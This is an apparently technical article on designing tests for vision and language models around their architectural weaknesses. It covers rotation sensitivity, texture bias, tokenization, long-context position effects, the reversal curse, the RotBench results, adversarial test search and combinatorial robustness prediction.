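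The test for whether the two causes depend on each other is less precise. It subtracts rotation's improvement in one design from its improvement in the other, so it combines four averages and has a standard error of 2.7 points. When either remedy works, the invented numbers give (30 − 6) − (5 − 4), or 23 points, which is far beyond chance, while a result of 4 points could be due to chance.

The developers can also test whether a detector learned to handle rotation in general or only for the objects it saw rotated. They rotate the cars in the training images but leave the buses upright, then test on rotated buses. A network with built-in equivariance should handle both cars and buses at quarter turns. An ordinary network may improve only on cars, as AlexNet in Alcorn and colleagues' experiment improved mainly on its training objects.

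### Evidence from learned equivariance

In most published results, training and scale matter more than the choice between convolution and other common designs. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Gruver, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) is the broadest comparison and measured 410 trained image classifiers. These included convolutional networks, vision transformers (which cut the image into square patches and relate the patches to each other) and mixers (another patch-based design).

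Their measure is the rate at which a network breaks equivariance as a change to the image begins. For rotation, the calculation turns the image x by a small angle t, runs the network f, turns the output back if it is a map, and compares it with the original output:

Lf(x) = limit, as t approaches 0, of (R₋ₜ f(Rₜx) − f(x)) / t,

where Rₜ means turning by t. A classifier's scores have no direction to turn back, so for them this is just the slope of each score against the angle. Squaring the slopes and averaging them over the scores and the images gives one error figure per network.

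More accurate classifiers had lower errors for shifts, rotations and shears. Among classifiers of similar accuracy, Gruver and colleagues found no significant difference between convolutional networks and the other designs, and some transformers were more equivariant than convolutional networks. This is surprising for shifts, because convolution is supposed to have the advantage there.

Splitting the measure by layer also helps to explain the result. In convolutional networks, much of the error for shifts came from downsampling and from nonlinear steps such as setting negative values to zero. In transformers, the largest part came from cutting the image into patches. Both designs contain nonlinear steps that create detail too fine for the grid to represent, which causes aliasing. In ResNet-50, each layer contributed almost the same share of the error for rotation as for shifts, which suggests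 that aliasing was the main source of both.

Zhang's fix for aliasing, which blurs the maps before downsampling, reduced the error in ResNet-50. Larger networks, more training images and better training methods reduced it more. One of these training methods blended pairs of images and pasted parts of one image into another, which has no obvious connection to equivariance.

The 410 classifiers differed in size, data and training as well as in design, so this comparison is not a two-by-two experiment. It also covers only classifiers. Gruver and colleagues cite a smaller 2021 study by Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos, which compared one convolutional network with one transformer and also found that data and augmentation mattered more than architecture.

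The slope is also limited as a test for overturned cars, because it describes only the start of a turn. Suppose a detector's confidence in a car turned by an angle θ is 0.5 + 0.4 cos θ. The confidence is 0.9 when the car is upright, 0.5 at 90 degrees and 0.1 at 180 degrees, but the slope at 0 degrees is zero. A zero slope at every angle would guarantee invariance to large turns, since a large turn is a series of small ones. But a measurement on ordinary photographs, which mostly show upright objects, covers only the first of these small turns.

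Gruver and colleagues did test large rotations in one case. They took a transformer already trained on many photographs and trained it further on handwritten digits rotated by random angles over the full circle. It misclassified 1.14% of the test digits, compared with 2.28% for Cohen and Welling's earlier group-equivariant network and 0.68% for a later equivariant design. A transformer can therefore learn rotation well when the training images contain every angle, but this doesn't show how it would handle angles or objects missing from training. Gruver and colleagues also found that equivariance to shifts got worse on images unlike the training set, such as medical scans, by similar amounts in convolutional networks and transformers.

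The 2025 test of eight convolutional classifiers and one transformer comes closer to a two-by-two experiment, because it trained the networks both with and without rotated images. The transformer was about as sensitive to rotation as the convolutional networks, but training on rotated images helped it much less. The architecture therefore made little difference to the sensitivity but may have affected how much training reduced it. One transformer is too few to tell whether this is true of transformers in general.

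### More than 200 networks and global shape

Researchers have also argued over the cause of another predicted weakness, the preference for texture over shape. A convolutional filter covers only a few pixels, so a network can often name an object from patches of fur or metal without using the object's outline. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) gives the example of a picture that combined the shape of a cat with the skin of an elephant. ResNet-50's top answer was "Indian elephant", with a score of 63.9%. The paper also reports that ResNet-50 relied mainly on shape when it was trained on pictures repainted in random artistic styles, which made texture useless as a clue. The architecture was the same both times, so the preference for texture is a tendency that different training data can change.

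In September 2026 Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University published a much larger comparison in the journal *iScience*. According to Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), they showed people and more than 200 neural networks altered versions of 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. The alterations removed different kinds of information:

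- Black silhouettes kept the outline and removed everything inside it.
- Isolated patterns, such as fur, kept the texture and removed the outline.
- Pictures filled with many small copies of an object kept its internal details and destroyed the overall outline.

The networks varied widely in design and training. All did worse than people when the silhouette was the only clue, and none reproduced the human pattern of results across all conditions.

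Networks of many designs can fail to use global shape because they learned from similar photographs, in which texture is nearly always present and usually enough to identify the object. A shared failure therefore does not show that their architecture prevents them from using shape. The press accounts do not establish whether architecture or training is the cause. Südostschweiz attributes the weakness to the way the algorithms work. Voss (2026), in *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot*, calls it structural but also gives training on large image collections as the leading hypothesis.

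*Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* describes a test with pictures that combined the outline of one object with the texture of another. Five of the best networks identified the object by its shape in 35% of trials, and people did so in 87%. The researchers told people whether to name the shape or the texture but gave the networks no such instruction. This difference cannot explain the whole gap, because the networks named either the shape or the texture in only 61% of trials.

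Evidence also suggests that training can close gaps of this kind. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* compares 50 people with over a thousand models on objects with fragmented outlines. Most models were near chance, but those trained on billions of images began to approach human accuracy. In *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026) report that networks trained on sequences of views of the same scene matched human accuracy in experiments on three-dimensional shape. In tests by University of Auckland researchers, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini were excellent at recognising objects, including from outlines and silhouettes, but poor at comparing unfamiliar shapes (*Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study*, 2026). Recognising a familiar silhouette may therefore not require a general grasp of shape.

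By contrast, Kayyam (2026) argues in *CNNs Don't See Shape* that the preference for texture comes from the convolutional design, that more data or augmentation will not fix it, and that networks need new architectures that combine information from the whole image. The retrained ResNet-50 relies more on shape than on texture, which is evidence against the strongest version of this claim but doesn't show that the network uses shape as well as people do.

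Experiments that vary the design and the training separately suggest that both matter. Doshi (2025), with Talia Konkle and George Alvarez, studied how networks join short line fragments into a continuous contour. Convolutional networks could do this if they were designed so that the area of the image each unit responds to grew gradually from layer to layer. They also needed training on gently curving lines to be sensitive to curvature in the way people are.

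An architecture can even set a limit that training cannot overcome. In another study, Doshi and colleagues (2025) used pairs of pictures that showed different objects but were made of the same pieces in different arrangements. A network called BagNet performed at chance. It examines small patches separately and adds up the evidence, so it cannot learn to use an arrangement that extends beyond its patches. Ordinary convolutional networks combine information over much larger areas, so this limit does not apply to them.

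### What the cause decides

A car that misses an overturned lorry is dangerous whatever the reason, so a failed requirement stays failed while the developers look for the cause. The cause determines what they should do next:

| Main cause | Remedy | Does the test carry over to the next model? |
|---|---|---|
| Test images | Correct the images or labels | Only after correction |
| Training data or augmentation | Add rotated examples and retrain | Yes, if the next model learns from similar data, whatever its design |
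| Architecture, as a tendency | Add rotated examples or change the component | Yes, if the next model keeps the component |
| Architecture, as a hard limit | Change the component or restrict the use | Yes, if the next model keeps the component, whatever its training data |

A mistaken diagnosis can waste time and computation. Developers who wrongly blame convolution may switch to an equivariant detector that takes longer to process each image, when a day of retraining with rotated photographs would have been enough. They may also wrongly blame the data and spend months collecting photographs of overturned vehicles for a network that cannot make good use of them.

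The mistake can also affect later tests. Suppose a company replaces its convolutional detector with a transformer and drops the rotation test because the new model has no convolutional layers. If the old detector failed because nearly every car in its training set was upright, and the new detector learns from the same set, the new one is likely to miss overturned cars too, and the company will no longer be testing for this.

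## Testing transformers and language models from their design

A company that replaces a convolutional detector with a transformer needs new tests as well as the old ones, because transformers have weaknesses of their own. Testers can look for these in the same way, by asking what each component discards, what assumptions are built into it and what fixed numbers it contains. The same questions apply to most language models, which are also transformers.

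### From text or image to output

A transformer works on a list of vectors, which are rows of numbers. For text, a tokenizer splits the input into tokens, which are common words or pieces of words, and the network looks up a learned vector for each token. A vision transformer cuts a picture into square patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and multiplies each patch's pixel values by a set of weights to get its vector. With patches of that size, a picture of 224 by 224 pixels gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches.

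The layers then apply self-attention, which calculates how relevant the other tokens are to each token and mixes in their vectors accordingly. The calculation doesn't depend on token order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would give the same three output vectors in a different order. Designers therefore mark positions, for example by adding a different vector at each place in the list. *Robustness of Similarity-based Positional Encoding Under Rotations* (2026) points out that a vision transformer loses all spatial structure without such position codes.

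In most language models, each token can draw only on the tokens before it, and the output is a probability for every possible next token. *A Tutorial on LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes how such a model assigns a probability to a whole text. It multiplies the probabilities of the single tokens:

P(x₁, …, x_T) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1}).

The program writes an answer by picking a likely next token, adding it to the text and running the network again. The network is also trained to predict the next token, so some of the predictions below depend on its training as much as on its architecture.

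### Tokens that hide letters

A token's vector does not list the token's letters. If a tokenizer splits "strawberry" into "straw" and "berry", the network does not receive the r's as separate inputs. It has to learn each token's spelling from training texts that happen to reveal it. Mistakes in spelling and counting letters are therefore likely, especially for rare words.

A tester can ask a language model how often a given letter occurs in each of several hundred words. As a control, the tester repeats the questions with spaces between the letters of each word, which usually gives every letter its own token. If accuracy rises, tokenization caused at least some of the errors. If accuracy stays low, the model has trouble counting.

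The control matters because counting errors can have other causes. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 correctly counted a string of 30 letters but also answered 30 for a string of 29. Hidden letters could make any count unreliable, but McCoy and colleagues pointed instead to how much more often 30 appears in text than 29.

Forming a word from the second letter of each word in a list is a better test of spelling, because the model needs to know a letter inside each token. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave this task to o1, an early OpenAI model trained to reason before answering. It got 99.9% right, compared with 100% for first letters, but used far more reasoning tokens for the second letters. It may have spelled out the words as it reasoned, which would turn each letter into a token, but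 OpenAI did not show users the reasoning. The predicted weakness had therefore largely disappeared by late 2024, at least for ordinary words.

A model that can run code can count the letters in a word without having learned its spelling. It writes the word into a short program, software converts the tokens back into letters, and the program counts them.

### Position in a long input

Every language model has a maximum input length. This is a hard limit, like DETR's 100 object queries, because text beyond it never reaches the network. Within the limit, attention can depend on position as well as content, so a model may overlook a fact because of where it appears in the input.

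*Lost in the Middle* (2023) introduced the standard test. The tester gives the model a question and a set of documents, only one of which contains the answer, then moves that document through the set and plots accuracy against its position. In another version, the tester gives the model a long list of keys and values and asks for the value of one key, which requires almost no understanding of the text. According to *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between* (2024), accuracy was highest when the answer was near the beginning or end and lowest when it was in the middle, and no model did equally well at all positions.

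*Found in the Middle* (2024) traces the effect to attention in Vicuna, a small open model. When the answer was in the middle, the model's responses were strongly biased towards the first document. Correcting the attention weights for position let the model find the answer, so it already had access to the information.

Longer inputs changed how accuracy varied with a fact's position. *HELMET* (2024) describes tests with facts at six evenly spaced depths in inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. Models generally did best with facts near the end, and in long inputs they often did better in the middle than at the start. A tester who compared only the middle with the end could therefore have missed the worst position. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so a tester needs to measure a current model again at positions throughout the input, using the input lengths that occur in practice.

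A system can avoid much of the problem by searching the documents with a program and passing only the relevant passages to the model. This also lets the system handle documents that exceed the model's maximum length.

### Facts learned in one direction

Suppose a training text names Daphne Barrington and then says which film she directed. Next-token training makes the film's title more probable after her name, but it does not directly make her name more probable after the title, because the network never has to predict the name from the words that follow it. A model trained on "A is B" may therefore fail when asked who or what B is.

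*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested whether language models that learn a fact in one order can recall it in the other. The training sentences described invented celebrities, so the models could not already know the facts. Some sentences put the name first and others put the description first, but each celebrity appeared in only one order. When a question reversed that order, the right answer was no more likely than random words, according to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024).

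Later experiments changed the training. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compares Llama with GLM, a language model with a different training objective. On one of the reversed tasks, GLM reached about 80% and Llama 0%. Because the two models also differ in other ways, the stronger evidence is that a new training method raised Llama's own accuracy by about 70 percentage points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) also greatly reduced the problem by training models on every text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact. The reversal curse is therefore a tendency that changes in training can reduce. More text of the usual kind may not remove it, because most facts are rare and even a huge collection may state them in only one order.

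Asking a current model about famous people is a poor test, since its training texts probably contain those facts in both orders. Invented facts work better, but the tester must be able to train the model on them. As a control, the tester can include the sentence stating the fact in the question. If the model then answers correctly in both directions, the difficulty lies in how training stored the fact. A system that can search the original text can find the sentence using either half of the fact.

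### Improbable answers

McCoy and colleagues started from the task that language models learn, which is to continue internet text, and made three predictions. Accuracy should be higher when the task is common, when the correct answer is a probable piece of text and, to a lesser extent, when the input is probable. They expected this even for tasks with a single correct answer, where probability should be irrelevant. GPT-4's results agreed:

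| Task | What varied | Favourable case | Unfavourable case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding a simple cipher | Probability of the answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | Probability of the answer | 97% | 53% |
| Translating into Pig Latin | Common or rare variant | 42% | 23% |
| Encoding a sentence in a cipher | Probability of the input | 21% | 11% |

For example, suppose a model has partly decoded a word, and the evidence favours the correct word over a wrong one by 20 to 1. If the wrong word is 100 times as common in that place, the combined odds favour it by 5 to 1. The result reads well, so the error is easy to overlook. GPT-4 decoded one ordinary sentence about planning as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

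GPT-4 showed the same pattern in arithmetic. It correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, which is the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. When asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2.

In McCoy and colleagues' follow-up, o1 did much better than earlier models, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It first seemed to do as well on rare tasks as on common ones. McCoy and colleagues suspected that the tasks were too easy to show a difference, so they made sorting harder by using only words that begin with "i". The model then did substantially worse at sorting in reverse alphabetical order than in alphabetical order. It also tended to use more reasoning tokens when the answer was improbable, so counting these tokens can reveal a weakness even when accuracy is near 100%.

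The follow-up mentions Python code as a possible remedy, because running a program doesn't involve judging probability. A few lines of code can decode any shift cipher, however strange the message.

Next-token prediction also makes a model write in a fixed order. The model cannot revise a token once it has written it, so it should do worse if it has to answer before explaining. *Thinking Out of Order* (2026) tests this by comparing next-token models with diffusion language models, which can fill in tokens in any order. When the answer had to come first, accuracy fell sharply in the next-token models but stayed about the same in the diffusion models, which settled uncertain tokens, such as the answer, last. The diffusion models' advantage weakened in some cases, but the comparison supports the explanation that the fixed writing order causes the drop.

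### Patches, position codes and rotation

A vision transformer has no more built-in knowledge of rotation than a convolutional network. *Eq.Bot* (2026) gives a short proof for quarter turns. Write xᵢ for the pixels of patch i, E for the weights and eᵢ for the position code. The vector for the patch is

zᵢ = E xᵢ + eᵢ.

A quarter turn moves the patch to a new place, σ(i), and rearranges the pixels inside it, which the matrix P describes. The vector at the new place is

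z′_σ(i) = E P xᵢ + e_σ(i).

The vectors would rotate with the image only if some matrix Q satisfied both EP = QE and e_σ(i) = Q eᵢ. Ordinary training does not enforce either condition.

If the weights don't meet the condition, the effect is the same as in convolution, where the filter for vertical edges gave no response once the edge had turned by 90 degrees. The position codes add another difficulty, because patches of sky have codes for the top in most photographs, but codes for the bottom once the photograph is rotated by 180 degrees.

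When a picture is rotated by 30 degrees, each new patch contains parts of several old ones, so reordering the patches cannot undo the rotation. *Harmformer* (2024) explains that self-attention does not cause this problem. If every patch were a single pixel and the position codes did not favour any direction, a rotation would only reorder the tokens, apart from interpolation and edge effects. But a picture 224 pixels square would then have 50,176 tokens instead of 196, and self-attention would compare about 2.5 billion pairs.

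Designers can guarantee equivariance with less computation if they limit it to a few angles. *Quick ViTs* (2025) describes vision transformers whose layers are equivariant to quarter turns and reflections. An ordinary vision transformer tends to be sensitive to rotation, but Gruver and colleagues' transformer learned to read digits at every angle when its training images included those angles. The rotation tests for convolutional detectors therefore apply unchanged to transformers.

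The tester should also check that pictures reach the network the right way up. Phones often store an upright photograph sideways, with a tag that tells viewing programs how to turn it. *Which Way Is Up?* reports that the official loading programs of four of its five 3D models ignored this tag, so a photograph that looks upright to the tester can reach the model on its side.

### RotBench

*RotBench*, published in 2026 at EACL, a computational linguistics conference, tests whether models that take both images and text can tell how a photograph has been rotated. It has a set of 300 images and a harder set of 50, with 25 images in both. The researchers cropped each photograph to a square so that models could not infer the rotation from its shape, and removed pictures that look much the same whichever way they are turned, such as a table seen from above.

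They turned each image by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees anticlockwise and asked the model to choose among the four angles. They shuffled the letters of the options for every question. The table shows the accuracy of ten of the fourteen models on the harder set, in percent, when the model answered without further help:

| Viewer | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99 | 99 | 99 | 97 |
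| GPT-5 | 100 | 41 | 81 | 59 |
| o3 | 100 | 45 | 70 | 48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 50 | 72 | 40 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95 | 63 | 85 | 19 |
| GPT-4o | 87 | 65 | 85 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 96 | 38 | 48 | 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 | 23 | 50 | 47 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100 | 25 | 48 | 43 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 95 | 57 | 3 | 15 |
| Molmo 7B | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The other four, all small open models, also did badly on sideways photographs. High accuracy at 0 degrees means little by itself, because a model that always answers "0", as Molmo did, gets 100% there. At 180 degrees, the stronger models recognised most of the upside-down photographs.

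If a model recognised every sideways photograph but guessed the direction, its accuracies at 90 and 270 degrees would add up to 100%. The sums for o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o are close to that, at 93%, 90% and 86%. When given only the sideways photographs from the larger set and asked for the direction, GPT-4o answered "anticlockwise" for 248 of the 300 turned anticlockwise and 259 of the 300 turned clockwise, so it was right 48% of the time. In the same test on the harder set, GPT-5 got 78 of 100 right, so its errors in the main test came partly from mistaking sideways photographs for upright or upside-down ones.

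Asking for step-by-step reasoning mostly moved the errors from one rotation to another. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 63% to 88% on images rotated 90 degrees but fell from 19% to 3% at 270 degrees. Adding captions, object boxes and depth maps did not help consistently. Showing all four rotated copies of an image at once, with instructions for comparing them, raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy to 71% at 90 degrees and 74% at 270, but made most of the weaker models less accurate.

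A voting procedure worked better for GPT-4o. The program rotates the photograph by a further 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, asks about each copy separately and subtracts the added angle from each answer. Suppose the photograph is at 270 degrees, and the model is right about upright and upside-down pictures but answers "90" for everything sideways. The copies are then at 270, 0, 90 and 180 degrees, and the model answers 90, 0, 90 and 180. Subtracting the added angles gives 90, 270, 270 and 270, so the majority answer, 270, is correct. With voting, GPT-4o reached 80% to 88% at all four angles. The procedure takes four times as many model calls and requires the photograph to be at one of the four angles.

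Fine-tuning, or further training on the task itself, solved only part of the problem. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL 7B on 1,000 other photographs. Accuracy at 180 degrees rose from 5% to about 80%, but accuracy at 90 and 270 degrees oscillated, falling at one angle whenever it rose at the other.

Neural networks can still learn to tell the direction of a quarter turn. Woehrer's best network estimated the angle of everyday photographs with an average error of 3.76 degrees, even after Woehrer had suppressed the traces of JPEG compression. In *Seeing Straight* (2025), a fine-tuned vision encoder, the part of a model that turns the image into vectors, identified the orientation of 96% of English documents and 92% of documents in Indian languages.

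In *Why MLLMs Struggle to Determine Object Orientations*, Gopinath, Krishnaswamy and Draper (2026) looked for where models lose information about a picture's angle. They trained linear formulas to predict the angle from the output of the vision encoders in four open models. The average error was under 3 degrees, although the complete models failed at the task, so the patches had not destroyed the information. But they trained each formula on some rotations of a picture and tested it on other rotations of the same picture, which is much easier than judging a new one. The experiment therefore does not establish that the rest of the model could read the angle of any photograph this way.

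### Recognising the turn and recognising the object

Naming a rotated object and telling that it has been rotated are different abilities, and they can conflict. A network should give an object the same name at every angle, but to report the angle, its output has to change with the rotation. A network whose internal vectors were perfectly invariant to rotation would name every overturned car correctly but do no better than chance at identifying the angle on RotBench.

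In practice, models can also recognise an object without recognising its angle. In Ollikka and colleagues' test, Gemini 1.5 Flash recognised 97.7% of objects in unusual poses, while on RotBench its successor, Gemini 2.0 Flash, correctly identified the rotation of only 25% of photographs turned 90 degrees. A tester who needs a model to do both can ask about the object and its angle in the same pictures and score the answers separately.

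In *Readable Yet Unpredictable*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that can read rotated text can also predict what a rotation will produce. They showed nine open models strings of characters that remain readable upside down, such as 168, which becomes 891. Most of the models could read both versions, but when shown only the original and asked for the result of a half turn, the best model got 6% right. They also failed when the strings were typed as text, so splitting images into patches cannot be the only cause.

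Newer models do better on some of these tasks, though unevenly:

- **Combining views.** On a task in *MultiView-Bench* (2026) with three views and a 90-degree rotation, accuracy rose from 6% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, and from 27% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 78% for Gemini 3.5 Flash.
- **Small turns of an object.** GPT-5.2 saw two pictures of an object, the second turned by 15 degrees, and had to name the direction and angle. *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models* (2026) reports that it was right for only one direction.
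- **Size of a turn.** The tests in *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) separate noticing that an object has turned from choosing which of three ranges the angle falls in. Training can improve estimates of the angle. *Fine-Tuning VLM for Enhancing AI's Spatial Intelligence* (2026) reports considerable gains, for familiar and arbitrary objects alike.

Wasif, Sandhu and Hu (2026), in *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts*, used eye-test charts on which every symbol is a letter E pointing up, down, left or right. They tested four chat products in a fast mode and a mode with longer reasoning:

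| Product | Fast | Longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 97.0% | 93.3% |
| Claude | 76.3% | 78.9% |
| Grok | 64.1% | 96.6% |
| Gemini | 43.0% | 64.4% |

In fast mode, Claude read every E correctly on the chart where they all pointed down and none correctly on the chart where they all pointed up. When all the letters on a chart pointed the same way, Gemini gave them all the same direction in 96% of trials, so it would have passed a consistency check even though most of its answers were wrong. Claude's accuracy was 25 to 27 percentage points lower in the chat product than through the API, so a result from one may not apply to the other.

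### Which predictions held

The cases differ in how much of the predicted weakness remained and in what a system can do about it:

| Design feature | Predicted failure | What later tests found | Kind | Help from tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Errors with letters inside words | Almost gone for second letters in o1 | Tendency | A program reads the letters |
| Maximum input length | Text beyond it has no effect | Follows from the design | Hard limit | A program searches the whole text |
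| Attention that depends on position | Overlooks facts in some places | Still uneven in 2024, but the middle was not always worst | Tendency | Search shortens the input |
| Training in one direction | Cannot reverse a fact | Other training methods largely removed it | Tendency | Search finds the sentence from either end |
| Next-token prediction | Errors when the answer is improbable | Smaller in o1, but still clear | Tendency | Code computes the answer |
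| Patches and position codes | Less accurate on turned images | Held unless training or a special design prevented it | Tendency | A program turns the image upright first |

The table omits the confusion between rotations of 90 and 270 degrees because the argument from patches does not predict that models would recognise a half turn but confuse the two quarter turns. The researchers found this pattern by testing all four angles separately.

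Tools help only if the model uses them correctly. *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model with tools for rotating and flipping images, but the model still has to choose the angle. Automatic correction can also introduce errors. The two orientation classifiers in *Which Way Is Up?* turned 95% to 100% of the rotated photographs upright, but wrongly rotated 3% to 5% of those that were already upright.

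A tester should therefore measure the model alone, the complete system, and how often the system calls the tool. Suppose a model counts letters correctly 60% of the time, a program counts them correctly 99% of the time, and the model calls the program for 80% of the questions. If it calls the program equally often for easy and hard words, the system is right 0.8 × 99% + 0.2 × 60% = 91.2% of the time. Most of the errors come from questions for which the model did not call the program, so teaching the model to call it more often would help more than improving the program.

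## What a passed test suite shows and what it misses

A detector that passes a suite of tests based on its architecture's known weaknesses handles the predicted conditions within the tested range. The result is much weaker evidence about unpredicted conditions or combinations of conditions, and it doesn't establish whether a car that uses the detector will brake.

### Weaknesses that nobody predicted

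A list of weaknesses contains only what its compilers thought of, but an automatic search can add to it. *Identifying Model Weakness with Adversarial Examiner* (Shu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that chooses each new test image based on the network's earlier answers. The paper compares this method to an interview, in which the examiner can pursue a weak spot, and a fixed test set to a standardised exam.

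Their images showed 3D models from ShapeNet, a collection with 55 classes of objects. The program controlled nine properties of each picture, including the camera's position and the strength of a lamp. The search had four steps:

1. For each class, take the 3D model that the classifier recognises with the most confidence.
2. Choose values for the nine properties and render the picture.
3. Record the classifier's confidence in the correct class.
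4. Use the results so far to choose values that should lower this confidence, and repeat for up to 500 rounds.

For step 4 they tried two methods. Reinforcement learning trains a small network to propose values and rewards it when the classifier does badly. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the results so far, then picks values for which the model predicts a failure or is still very uncertain. The table shows the average confidence of ResNet34, a common classifier, in the correct class, in percent:

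| Search method | Start | 100 rounds | 300 rounds | 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 69.0 | 68.6 | 38.9 | 13.1 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 64.2 | 54.9 | 48.1 | 45.6 |

Bayesian optimisation found weaknesses sooner, but reinforcement learning eventually found worse ones.

Shu and colleagues also tested whether the search would find a weakness they had planted. They trained a classifier only on views within 30 degrees of horizontal, so it never saw objects from directly above or below. They plotted 200 pictures of a can, 100 random and 100 from the search. The misclassified pictures included two large groups, one seen from above and one from below. A search like this could therefore reveal that a detector has trouble with overturned cars, even if no tester had suspected it.

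The search can only find weaknesses that involve the properties it controls. With these nine, it could not find that a detector misses one of two people standing close together. Some failures may also be unavoidable. Shu and colleagues noted that barrels and bowls look alike from below, so a person needs to check the pictures before counting such failures as errors. Because the program searches for bad conditions, its results do not estimate how often the network fails in use.

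### Neuron coverage

Neuron coverage is another way to look for gaps in a suite. It is the share of a network's neurons (the units that compute its internal numbers) whose output exceeds a set level for at least one test input. The idea comes from ordinary software testing, where testers measure how much of the code their tests run.

A test suite can have high neuron coverage and still lack images it needs. Upright cars may activate most of the neurons that an overturned car would, so adding an overturned car would barely raise coverage. Arif and colleagues cite studies in which higher coverage did not necessarily reveal more errors and often led to unnatural test images.

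Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*, compared coverage with other ways of choosing which inputs to label and test. They selected 50, 100, 150 or 200 inputs from larger sets of images, film reviews and phone apps. These are the averages for their 22 classification settings, with an average of 125 inputs selected:

| How the program chose the inputs | Errors found | Error in the estimated accuracy |
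|---|---|---|
| At random | 16 | 2 percentage points |
| By neuron coverage | 9 | 14 percentage points |
| By surprise | 105 | 73 percentage points |

Surprise here compares the network's internal response to an input with its responses to the training data. It is high when the response is close to its responses for a different class.

Coverage found fewer errors than random choice in these settings. But it found more when the task was to predict a steering angle from a road image, with an average of 66 errors against 38 for random choice, and it was the best of the methods that apply to that task. The study did not include object detectors, so it does not show whether coverage would help test them.

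Choosing test inputs by surprise found by far the most errors, but it gave a very inaccurate estimate of accuracy (right-hand column) because the chosen inputs were unusually difficult. Any targeted suite, including one motivated by architecture, has the same bias. To estimate how often the detector fails in use, developers need a separate random sample from the operational design domain.

### Several changes at once

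A real accident can combine an overturned lorry with rain and poor light. The number of combinations to test grows quickly. Three kinds of change at six levels each, counting "no change" as a level, give 6³ = 216 combinations, and four kinds give 1,296.

Arif and colleagues' framework, TESTIFAI, runs the simpler tests and predicts the rest. Write σ for a combination of levels, such as (2, 4, 0) for contrast at level 2, scale at level 4 and no blur. The robustness of a network M at σ is the share of test inputs that it still gets right:

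r(σ) = (1/N) Σ 1[M(π_σ(xᵢ)) = yᵢ].

Here N is the number of inputs, π_σ applies the changes to input xᵢ, and yᵢ is the correct answer for that input. The bracket is 1 if the network is right and 0 if it is wrong. Aggregate robustness is the average of r(σ) over a chosen set of combinations.

If changes act independently, Arif and colleagues predict their combined result by multiplying the separate results. This rule also worked well for Abbas and Deny's objects when both orientation and size were changed. Arif and colleagues check for independence with a chi-squared test that compares these products with the measured results for pairs of changes.

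The product is accurate only if the network is right on nearly all unchanged inputs. Suppose the network gets 90% of unchanged inputs right, and two changes have no effect. Each change then has a robustness of 0.9, and the product is 0.81, although the true value for the pair is 0.9. Dividing the product for a pair by the accuracy on unchanged inputs corrects this. For three changes, the tester divides by the square of that accuracy.

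Changes often do interact, so TESTIFAI does not rely on the product. It works in four steps:

1. Run the network on the unchanged inputs, on every single change and on every pair of changes. For three kinds of change, this takes 1 + 15 + 75 = 91 tests.
2. Stop each test early once the results from successive batches of 100 inputs are nearly the same.
3. Train a random forest, a set of decision trees whose predictions the program averages, to predict from the levels whether the network will be right.
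4. Use it to predict the 125 combinations of three changes. The user can then ask for the average over any region, such as "blur above 2 and brightness at 5".

Arif and colleagues tried this on five tasks, including object detection with YOLOv11 on 1,000 street images. To check the predictions, they also ran all the combinations. More than 90% of the 216 predictions were within 0.1 of the measured value, but that includes the 91 tests the forest had learned from. A harder check used the 27 combinations in which all three changes were at level 3 or above, none of which the forest had seen. Across the five tasks, the largest error in the average over these 27 combinations was 0.109. They summarize the aggregate error as below 7%.

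Leaving out the combinations of three changes cut the number of network runs by 58%. Early stopping increased the cut to between 62% and 83% on four tasks and made no difference on the fifth, which compared pairs of questions. With four kinds of change, single changes and pairs make up only 171 of the 1,296 tests (13%), and the prediction errors were comparable.

The predictor also has a structural weakness. A random forest averages results from its training data, so it cannot predict a robustness below the worst one in that data. If three changes together do more damage than any pair, its prediction is too optimistic. Arif and colleagues found that adding some tests with three changes improved the predictions, and the most severe combinations are the best ones to add. Their error figures are predicted minus measured robustness, so a positive value means an optimistic prediction, although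 the paper describes it the other way round.

Combined changes can also make an image unrecognisable even to people. TESTIFAI can predict an image-quality score in the same way and exclude combinations whose score passes a limit, but a person has to look at examples to set that limit.

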